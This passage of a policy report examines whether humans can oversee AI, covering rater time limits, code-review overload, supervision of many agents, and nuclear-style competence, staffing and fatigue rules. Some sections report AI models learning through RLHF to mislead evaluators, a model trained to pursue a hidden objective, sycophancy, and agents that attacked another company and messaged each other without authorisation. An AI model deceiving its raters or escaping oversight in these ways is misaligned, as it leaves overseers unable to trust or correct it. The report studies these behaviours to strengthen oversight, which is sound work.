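The people who grade AI answers work under time limits too, and some have to judge subjects they do not know. Google uses contractors, many employed by the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, to rate its Gemini models' answers for truthfulness and other qualities. Their guidelines used to tell them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise in, for example, coding or mathematics. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had reversed this rule. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* quotes the new wording, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were told to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the knowledge. They could skip a task only if it was missing essential information, such as the whole answer, or contained harmful material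 that required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that raters had been allowed to skip tasks so that somebody better qualified could do them. A rater with no scientific background could previously skip a question about a rare heart condition, but now had to rate the answer. Google defended the change in a statement to Engadget, reported in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. It said that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help to measure its systems. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because the company was asking raters to judge only what they understood.

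Google's defence is reasonable for layout and tone, which a layperson can judge even in an answer about cardiology. It is weaker for facts, because combining many ratings does not remove errors that most people without medical training would miss. Google could use the notes to solve this by giving less weight to ratings marked "no domain knowledge" or sending those answers to a specialist, but it has not said whether it does either.

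Time limits make the problem worse. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that contractors at two other firms, some earning $14 an hour, sometimes had as little as three minutes to check an answer from Bard, Gemini's predecessor (relayed in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*). In September 2025 the *Guardian* reported that GlobalLogic raters' time per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, in which they might have to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. One rater with no expertise in medicine had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google again replied that the ratings were one of many measurements it combined and did not directly affect its models.

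Some of these raters, the "super raters", had to have a master's degree or a doctorate, according to Tom's Hardware, but a doctorate in history does not help anyone check a chemotherapy dose. WIRED reported the same month that more than 200 contractors had lost their work in at least two rounds of cuts. Google told the magazine that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, according to Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*. That may be correct under employment law, but TechCrunch reported that the instruction not to skip specialist questions came from Google.

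Raters at other companies describe similar pressure. A communications expert who worked through a talent broker for a leading AI laboratory told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that the client sharply cut the time for each task while the project's workforce tripled, and that anyone who ran over the limit was not paid for the task. A rater who notices something odd near the end of the allotted time therefore risks losing the payment by checking it. Raters can also save time by asking a chatbot. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relayed a 404 Media report that some people who train OpenAI's models had cheated by using AI. A rater who copies a chatbot's judgment does not provide an independent check, because the chatbot may share the faults of the model under review.

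These accounts come from contractors and leaked guidelines, and none measures how many errors the raters missed. Most of the work is grading everyday answers, but mistakes would matter more if companies used the same arrangements to grade answers about pathogens or self-harm.

### Training on human approval

Hurried ratings can also change the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second program to predict those ratings, then train the model to score well with that program. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training rewards the model for producing it.

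In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. They recruited 35 experienced readers, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, after seeing the model's choice and argument. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

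After training, evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The table gives the share of all judgements that were wrong and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
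| Questions, with general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On the first task, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They put in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests, which many faulty programs passed. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models misled evaluators far less often.

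The time limits restrict what the experiment can show. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. Three minutes was only enough to search for relevant passages. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time or compare experts with novices, so the study cannot show how much more time or expertise would have helped. The models were also small, even by 2024 standards.

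In 2025 a group that had reviewed the experiment's code argued on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, that bugs in the training set-up probably explained much of the result. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often current models deceive their raters, though the group accepted the general argument that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

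In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who asked a chatbot what to buy. Training on the customers' immediate ratings made them more satisfied with the advice but worse served by it. When the customers rated the advice after learning how their purchase turned out, the trained model was more useful and more truthful. OpenAI partly blamed a similar signal, users' thumbs-up ratings, for the sycophantic GPT-4o update it released. A rater who has seen the consequences of advice can judge it better than one who has seen only the answer, but the consequences of advice on a laboratory procedure may take weeks to appear.

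### Code review at a company that doubled its output

The best measurements of an overloaded review process come from software engineering. Developers normally submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company, which the paper does not name, shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

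It met the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI was writing about 90% of them, and the median request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The total number of requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of code reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests to deal with.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
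|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| At least one written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| At least one review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may read a sound change carefully and have no comments, but reviewers who handled about twice as many requests and commented on no more of them were probably reading each one less carefully.

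The delays behaved much as queueing theory would predict. Before the increase, He and colleagues found, 90% of requests that received a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours. That time reached 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across all requests fell much further after their own peak, because the company let more requests bypass this kind of review.

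Two common signs of quality hardly changed. Developers still merged most of what they submitted (91% before and 85% at the end), and the share of requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written changes also didn't have to fix bugs unusually often in the following two weeks, once He and colleagues adjusted for their submitting more changes of every kind. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have undone more changes if many of them had visibly broken the company's products.

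A flat merge rate shows much less, because if reviewers become more lenient, the rate can stay the same while the code gets worse. Reverts happen only after somebody notices a fault, and a security flaw may cause no visible trouble for months. Reverts can also fall as a share of requests while rising in number. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, each developer's reverts had grown 1.4-fold and all requests 1.8-fold. They had no records of outages, security incidents or how easy the code was to maintain, and they say they cannot rule out a decline in quality.

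He and colleagues regard the increase in output as an upper bound for the industry because the company gave developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it, but the shift from human to automated review is clear from the records.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a formal review from someone other than the author, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave every contributor equal weight, so a few prolific people probably caused it. Among "fleet operators", contributors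 who appear to run many coding agents, the rate fell below 30%. Only about half of this group's requests had received a review in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the pattern was reversed for pull requests that people wrote alone. A company with many newcomers would want their AI-assisted changes reviewed more closely than those of core members, because the people who know a system least are the least likely to notice when an AI has misunderstood it.

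Reviewers now use AI to cope with the volume of code that AI produces. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand a request or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes within a request deserved most attention. Where AI tools had already commented on a request, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. AI can give a tired reviewer more time for the hard parts, but a reviewer who looks mainly at what it flags will miss the problems it misses, and checking its comments also takes time.

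### Supervising many agents

AI companies do not appear to have published how many agents each employee supervises, although the number would help outsiders judge whether supervision is realistic. Researchers who study people in charge of several robots use a measure called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich described in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). It is the number of machines one person can keep busy:

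fan-out = (time a machine can work unattended + time each intervention takes) / time each intervention takes

If an agent works for 30 minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes five minutes, one person can supervise at most seven agents (a fan-out of seven). This is possible only if the agents never need attention at the same time. If their requests come at random, a supervisor with seven agents will be busy 82% of the time, and on average two of the agents will be waiting for a decision or receiving one. With better agents that can work for two hours unattended, the limit rises to 25, but the supervisor then has to catch up on two hours of work in five minutes.

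Fan-out also counts only the moments when an agent or a monitor requests human help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not request any, and no ratio of staff to agents would have helped until somebody knew where to look.

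## Qualification and training requirements for decision-makers

A company that hires more reviewers to shorten its queue of alerts still has to check whether they can judge the alerts well. The law requires nuclear power companies to check the competence of everyone whose work could affect safety, and their regulators have spent decades refining the method. AI companies have looser duties, partly because few people agree on what an expert in AI safety has to know.

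### From a list of tasks to proof of competence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions to the licence of every nuclear site in Great Britain. Condition 12, which ONR's *Licence Condition 12* reproduces for inspectors, allows "only suitably qualified and experienced persons" to perform duties that could affect safety. For the most important operations, the licence holder must also appoint "duly authorised persons" as supervisors, who have to know the plant and its safety case. Condition 10 requires suitable training for everyone responsible for work that could affect safety.

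ONR leaves the details to the company but expects it to work in a logical order. ONR's *Licence Condition 10* recommends the systematic approach to training, which starts by analysing the job and ends by checking whether the training worked. The table applies the main steps to an invented post at an AI company.

| Step | Example: a responder to alerts about AI agents |
|---|---|
| List the roles that can affect safety | Whoever answers alerts at night, including deputies and contractors |
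| Break each role into tasks | Trace an alert, decide within 30 minutes whether to pause the run, tell the right teams |
| State the competence each task needs | Read network logs, recognise coordination between agents, know how training can reward it |
| Compare this with what the person can already do | A network engineer needs only the lessons on model behaviour |
| Choose training that suits the task | Lessons on reinforcement learning, supervised shifts, replays of past incidents |
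| Assess the person against the stated standard | The responder judges recorded alerts without knowing how each one ended |
| Limit the person's duties until they pass | A colleague must confirm any decision to let a run continue |
| Reassess the person and revise the training | Fresh recordings after every major model, and lessons from real mistakes |

Attending training does not show that someone is competent, so they also need to be assessed. ONR's *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022) asks companies to show that an assessment predicts performance in the real job, depends as little as possible on the assessor's opinion and would give the same result if repeated. The assessor should preferably not have trained the candidate. A written exam can test whether someone understands heat transfer, but it is a poor test of how well they operate a remote-controlled arm.

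A company may excuse experienced recruits from part of the training if it assesses them to the same or an equivalent standard. This approach would have suited the product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security work in 2026. Most could have skipped the basics of software engineering, but each would have had to show they could do the new tasks before doing them alone.

ONR also wants companies to analyse roles at every level "up to and including the Board", because a director's poor decision can create a weakness that stays hidden for years. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, does not define what the company's chief executive must know.

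ONR does not examine or authorise individuals itself. Its inspectors sample training records, check that appointments are still valid and walk round the plant with staff, asking them to explain their roles. If ONR considers a duly authorised person unfit and notifies the company, the company must stop that person from acting in the role.

American regulators license reactor operators individually. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, a trainee must make at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a simulator that copies its control room. The candidate then takes a written examination and an operating test, which includes a walk through the plant and usually a simulator session. The test covers ordinary tasks, emergencies and teamwork in the control room. A candidate who fails can reapply after two months, after six months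 if they fail again, and after two years for each later failure.

A licence covers one plant and lasts six years. Operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each retraining programme, which can last at most 24 months. They must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves the examinations and may run them itself, though plant owners can write and mark the written papers.

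The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed the need for better training and testing of nuclear reactor operators. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They all held federal licences, but these showed only that they could handle the events their examiners had anticipated. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called their training greatly deficient and found that their simulator was not programmed to reproduce these conditions. Congress called for simulator training and tests in a 1982 law, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced the rules in 1987, according to the Federal Register (1994).

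A nuclear reactor changes little from year to year, yet its training simulator must still model its most recent load of fuel. AI companies would have to update their drills more often, with each generation of models, because a model may be out of date within months. There is also no clean measurement of how many accidents the nuclear rules prevent, because they cover every commercial reactor in the country and leave no untrained group for comparison.

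### What binds AI companies and their customers

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers the knowledge of staff at companies that develop AI systems or use them at work. From 2 February 2025, these companies had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy", according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). An amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Companies now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", as quoted in *AI literacy* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. They do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a given level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026).

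AI literacy means having the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its opportunities and risks. A general course could support that, but it would not teach staff how to judge an evaluation of a model's ability to help someone work with a pathogen. National authorities supervise the AI literacy duty, and under the new wording they can more easily check what a company did to train its staff than whether the staff learned enough.

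The Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". This wording is close to the nuclear condition because it requires both authority and competence, but the Act does not set a test for either.

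The Omnibus postponed these duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that EU legislators separated the amendments from a larger package and hurried them through so that the delay would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

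The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A researcher who decides whether to stop a sandboxed test therefore needs no particular competence under Articles 4 or 26.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security covers evaluations before release, and signatories promise that their evaluation teams will "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge". Suggested evidence includes a PhD, the design of a widely used evaluation method or three years of relevant work. Equivalent research or engineering experience also counts, as does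 experience from a neighbouring field when the field is new.

Signatories also promise evaluation teams adequate staff, computing power, model access and time, and the code indicates that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. Senior management must oversee the resources given to people responsible for severe risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused but must still comply with the Act by other means. The AI Office checks compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. The code sets qualifications for the people who evaluate a model but not for the executive who reads the results and approves its release.

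ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI, covers a wider range of staff, because its competence clause applies to anyone whose work affects the organisation's AI performance. The organisation must determine what competence these people need and ensure that they have it "on the basis of appropriate education, training, or experience". It must also fill any gaps, check whether the remedy worked and keep evidence. The clause covers most of the nuclear steps in a few lines. But the standard is voluntary, and each organisation decides what level of competence to require. Private certification firms check the organisation's management system and issue a certificate. Outsiders can see the certificate, but the evidence on individual posts normally stays inside the company. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification.

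California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act sets no minimum qualifications for the outside assessors or for the staff who make safety decisions. A company could therefore publish a truthful account of an assessment by people who knew too little to do it properly.

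### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) directly concerns the executive who approves a model. Companies increasingly support approval decisions with safety cases, and a good one used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this is no longer true, because staff work under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody has properly understood. They propose two documents to supplement the safety case.

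The first, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available knowledge is sufficient for a particular decision. Its writers must show that the argument is coherent and supported by evidence, list their simplifications, and explain why each is accurate enough for the purpose. They also compare the case with knowledge from other fields and explain any surprising difference.

The second is a Personal Understanding Statement by the person who decides. That person must show a grasp of four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the reason for choosing this decision over the alternatives. For each of the four, the decision-maker demonstrates five abilities:

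- reason from the evidence to the conclusion
- explain the case in their own words
- predict what would change if, for example, one piece of evidence proved weak
- challenge the case by finding plausible objections
- revise the case and say what the revision would require

Some of the tests resemble an oral examination. Decision-makers might have to defend the case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. They do not need to master every part of the case and may rely on a specialist if they record this and justify their trust, which Barrett and colleagues call "warranted deference". They also keep a register of what they do not understand and state whether the decision depends on each item. If it does, they have to learn more, justify relying on someone else or refuse to decide.

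Decision-makers must also investigate any unease about the case and record how they resolved it. OpenAI had no such rule in April 2025, when it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy tried the method for 12 weeks. They played the staff of an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work beside people and wanted an AI agent to write its software. The team first considered relying on a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model was incapable of dangerous scheming, the secret pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. That case covered use inside Google and concerned severe harm, which a review had taken to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

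The team could not make a convincing case for general use of the model, so it narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for one department and added new controls. Even then, it decided to invest in more controls and evidence before anyone considered deployment. Barrett and colleagues' main finding, in their view, is that the attempt to show sufficient understanding changed both the system and the decision. While writing their personal statements, team members also discovered gaps in their own understanding, although they had helped to build the case.

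This evidence is encouraging but thin. The same small team wrote the case and played the decision-maker, with support from Robin Bloomfield, who had developed the method's main ideas. There was no comparison team using an ordinary safety case, which might also have found the problems. Most importantly, the team devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but did not run them, so nobody yet knows whether people who pass them make better decisions. A second exercise only sketched how the method might apply to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI.

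Barrett and colleagues also leave open how long a chain of trust can be. A chief executive might defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers. Even if each has good reason to trust the next, the chief executive may be unable to tell whether the engineers are right. Written statements would at least show an auditor what each person understands and what they take on trust.

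### Whether anybody is an expert yet

The main objection to competence requirements is that AI safety is too young to have proven experts. Nobody had seen a swarm of AI agents attack another company before July 2026, so no examiner could have certified a responder as experienced in stopping one. A regulator who wrote a syllabus now might require staff to learn the mistakes of the first people to claim expertise.

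The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offer a way to test this objection. They began from opposite positions, as Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that people can develop reliable intuition under two conditions. Similar signs must tend to precede similar outcomes in their surroundings, and they must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn these patterns. People can feel just as confident where neither condition holds, so confidence does not show that their intuition is reliable.

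Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions for some judgements. Klein's colleagues found that experienced nurses could recognise infections in premature babies before blood tests confirmed them. Stock pickers mostly do not meet the conditions. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor who believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself.

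A reviewer at an AI company can face a milder version of this problem. Someone who dismisses an alert as harmless will usually hear nothing more about it, and may take the silence as proof of good judgement. The two conditions therefore hold to different degrees across the decisions that AI companies ask their staff to make.

| Decision | Regular cues | Feedback in ordinary work | Can practice supply the feedback? |
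|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a common network alert | Strong | Within hours | Yes |
| Stop a test in which agents misbehave | Moderate, and they change with each model | Within days, if somebody investigates | Largely, through replays and staged incidents |
| Grade advice on a laboratory procedure | Strong for someone who has done the procedure | Seldom, unless somebody tries the advice | Yes, with answers whose accuracy is known |
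| Refer a user to the police | Weak | Rare, since most cases have no visible outcome | Only partly |
| Classify a model's dangerous abilities | Mixed | After months, or never | Partly, with models whose abilities are known |
| Approve a release | Weak | After months, and harm may have other causes | Little |

These ratings are judgements, and their order matters more than the exact labels. The objection is weakest for the first three decisions, because intrusion response and microbiology are established fields in which people have had years of feedback, and a company can require that knowledge today. Even the June 2026 alert at OpenAI included unauthorised messages between agents, a sign that trained staff could learn to recognise.

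The objection is strongest for release decisions. A chief executive who approves six major releases a year needs more than three years to make 20 such decisions, and may never learn which harmless releases were close calls. An assessor could not honestly certify that person as a proven expert. However, Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, and an executive can still reason carefully from evidence and explain that reasoning to an assessor. Where intuition is unreliable, companies have more reason to use written criteria, second opinions and small, reversible release stages.

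Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem with new types of plant, which have no operating history. ONR still expects their owners to define competence, but advises them to rely more on expert judgement, simulation and table-top exercises until experience accumulates.

AI researchers have shown that they can create useful practice where real feedback is missing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only converse with the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data. One exercise is not enough to certify anyone, and the teams differed in access as well as membership. But the organisers knew the right answer, so they could promptly tell each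 team whether it had found the problem.

Such exercises are still easier than reality in one respect, because the participants know there is something to find. Including some models with no hidden aim would make them more realistic and show which participants raise false alarms.

### Degrees, licences and tests

Qualification requirements can also exclude capable people. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the best-known researchers on the inner workings of neural networks, has no university degree. A rule reserving safety decisions for people with doctorates would exclude him but admit someone with a doctorate in an unrelated part of computer science. It would also favour people who could afford years of study, and could leave a company short of staff as its work grows.

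Performance tests can address much of this concern. Under American law, reactor operators must meet health requirements and pass tests to get a licence. The law does not require a degree, although plant owners can set their own entry requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may waive the tests for someone who has extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, has worked safely there and knows the new plant.

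Research on hiring suggests that work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, are a useful but far from conclusive guide to later performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998) combined decades of studies to estimate how closely different measures matched later job performance. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, years of education scored 0.10 and work samples 0.54. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that such estimates were too high, and lowered the figure for work samples to 0.33.

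Hospitals with more graduate nurses have lower death rates, which suggests that degrees may still provide information that a short test misses. It is sensible to treat a degree as one piece of evidence among several, roughly as the EU code does.

The expense and trouble of a test may put off good applicants as well as weak ones. Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan (2008) suggested this in *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?*, which studied American states that required new schoolteachers to pass a standard examination. Teachers' pay rose, but their quality, judged by educational background, did not. An AI company that tests experienced engineers could lose some of them to a competitor that does not, which is an argument for the same requirement across the industry.

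A test also has to be long enough to tell good judgement from luck. If responders must judge at least eight out of ten recorded alerts correctly, someone who is right 60% of the time would pass in 17% of attempts, and someone who is right 90% of the time would fail in 7%. With 20 alerts and a pass mark of 16, those figures fall to 5% and 4%. The test has to include harmless alerts, or a responder could pass by calling everything dangerous.

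It also matters who sets the examination, because a company that wants to fill its shifts has a reason to make it easy. The American rules deal with this by letting plant owners write their own examinations but requiring the commission's approval before anyone takes them. An outside evaluator could do the same for AI companies if they shared enough recorded incidents. The agent transcripts METR received for its review of the Hugging Face attack would be enough for many examinations, although staff who had read about the attack would recognise the most famous transcripts.

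## Minimum staffing, working hours and checks on reorganisation

A responder who has passed every test can still make bad decisions when alone on a night shift, after sixteen hours of work, or in a team that has just lost its specialist. Nuclear and chemical regulators therefore also set rules on how many people must be on duty, how long they may work and how a company may change its structure.

### Licensed operators on every shift

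American nuclear plants must keep a minimum number of licensed operators on duty. In 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required a senior operator in the control room at all times except during cold shutdown. Each site therefore needed at least two senior operators, so that one could stay in the control room while the other, the shift supervisor, walked round the plant. A 1983 regulation, now part of the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, set the minimum numbers for each type of site. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators on every shift.

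Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people at 40 hours each, or about five after a 15% allowance for leave, illness and training. An AI company that wanted one security responder and one specialist in model behaviour awake and on duty at all times would need about ten competent people, five for each post.

For newer types of reactor, applicants propose the number, positions and qualifications of their operators instead of following a number set by the regulator, the NRC. If the plant depends on human action in an emergency, the applicant must support the proposal with an analysis of the work. The NRC must approve the plan, and the plant must then follow it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* also requires the plan to explain how shift staff can reach an engineer in all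 conditions, in case they meet a situation that their procedures and training do not cover. The engineer must know the plant and hold a relevant degree or a professional licence.

This second approach suits AI companies better because nobody knows how many responders a model needs when it did not exist six months earlier. The requirement for an engineer is also close to what OpenAI's on-call staff needed on 27 June 2026, when they understood the network but not the model.

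### Testing whether a chemical plant has enough staff

Around 2000 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, noticed that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. It commissioned a method for checking whether the remaining staff could still control an emergency. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes the method. When Conlin later applied it to the evidence from the Longford accident, the site failed.

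The assessors choose several accident scenarios and work out how the staff on duty would handle each one. They check that a skilled operator watches the process continuously, without distraction from phone calls, paperwork or nuisance alarms, and that anyone the operator needs can arrive soon enough to help. A second part of the assessment grades the organisation on matters such as fatigue, training and whether staff would be willing to shut the plant down.

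According to FABIG's *HSE CRR 348/2001*, a summary by a technical group on fire and explosion hazards, the method flags when a site has too few staff but does not calculate a minimum or ideal number. HSE's *Human factors* guidance recommends using it before and after a change in staffing. The method can test only the scenarios somebody thought to include, so a plant could pass and still be unprepared for another kind of accident.

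OpenAI could have run a timed drill early on a Sunday morning, using an alert like the one of Sunday 19 July 2026 as the scenario. On that day, staff had two hours and forty minutes before the agents read the stored secrets, but took more than twice that long to begin stopping the runs. A drill could have revealed the delay beforehand, and whether it came from too few people, missing knowledge or the lack of a tool for finding the runs.

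### Limits on working hours

American nuclear plants also have to limit fatigue. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Work hours* sets these limits for each person it covers:

| Period | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Any 24 hours | At most 16 hours of work |
| Any 48 hours | At most 26 hours of work |
| Any 7 days | At most 72 hours of work |
| Between work periods | A break of at least 10 hours, or 8 when a crew is changing schedule |
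| Any 9 days | A break of at least 34 hours |
| Up to six weeks | An average of at most 54 hours a week, or a minimum number of days off |

Suppose a responder works on an incident from 9 a.m. on Monday until 1 a.m. on Tuesday. They have reached the 16-hour limit and cannot return until 11 a.m. They may then work only ten more hours before 9 a.m. on Wednesday, because of the limit on work in any 48-hour period. The company therefore needs someone else who can take over the incident.

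Plants originally had to give workers a minimum number of days off, a requirement that the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, considered too complex and inflexible. The institute proposed an average of 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter (Federal Register, 2011). The regulator accepted the 54-hour average as an alternative but limited the averaging period to six weeks. Someone who otherwise worked 40 hours a week could have worked five 72-hour weeks in a row under the institute's proposal, but can work only two under the rule.

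The limits cover workers whose mistakes can cause immediate harm, such as operators, maintenance workers and security officers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains that they leave out engineers whose calculations are checked by a second engineer and approved by a third person. By the same reasoning, an AI company's limits would have to cover on-call staff, who may have to decide within half an hour. They could leave out the specialists who classify models only if somebody really checked their work. The studies of code review suggest that such checks weaken as the volume of work grows.

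On-call work from home needs its own rule. A nuclear worker may give up to about 30 minutes of unscheduled telephone help during a break without it counting as work. Under that rule, someone paged at 3 a.m. who worked until 3:40 would need a new ten-hour break and could not start again until 1:40 p.m. An AI company that followed the rule would soon learn how many alerts its staff were handling at night, because the next day's shifts would have gaps.

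Hospital experiments show that limiting hours can reduce serious errors, but may not if workloads rise. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan et al., 2004) found that junior doctors made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, than on one without those shifts. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan et al., 2020), a trial in six children's intensive care units, found the opposite. Doctors on the shorter shifts made more serious errors, 97 per 1,000 patient-days against 79. They also had more patients each, 8.8 on average against 6.7, and the difference in error rates disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this. A company that limits reviewers' hours without hiring more of them may therefore reduce their fatigue but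 overload them.

The nuclear rule guards against this by requiring plants to review actual hours and waivers every year to judge whether they have enough staff. A plant that often needs waivers probably has too few people. Outsiders cannot make the same check at OpenAI without knowing its responders' hours.

### Organisational change control

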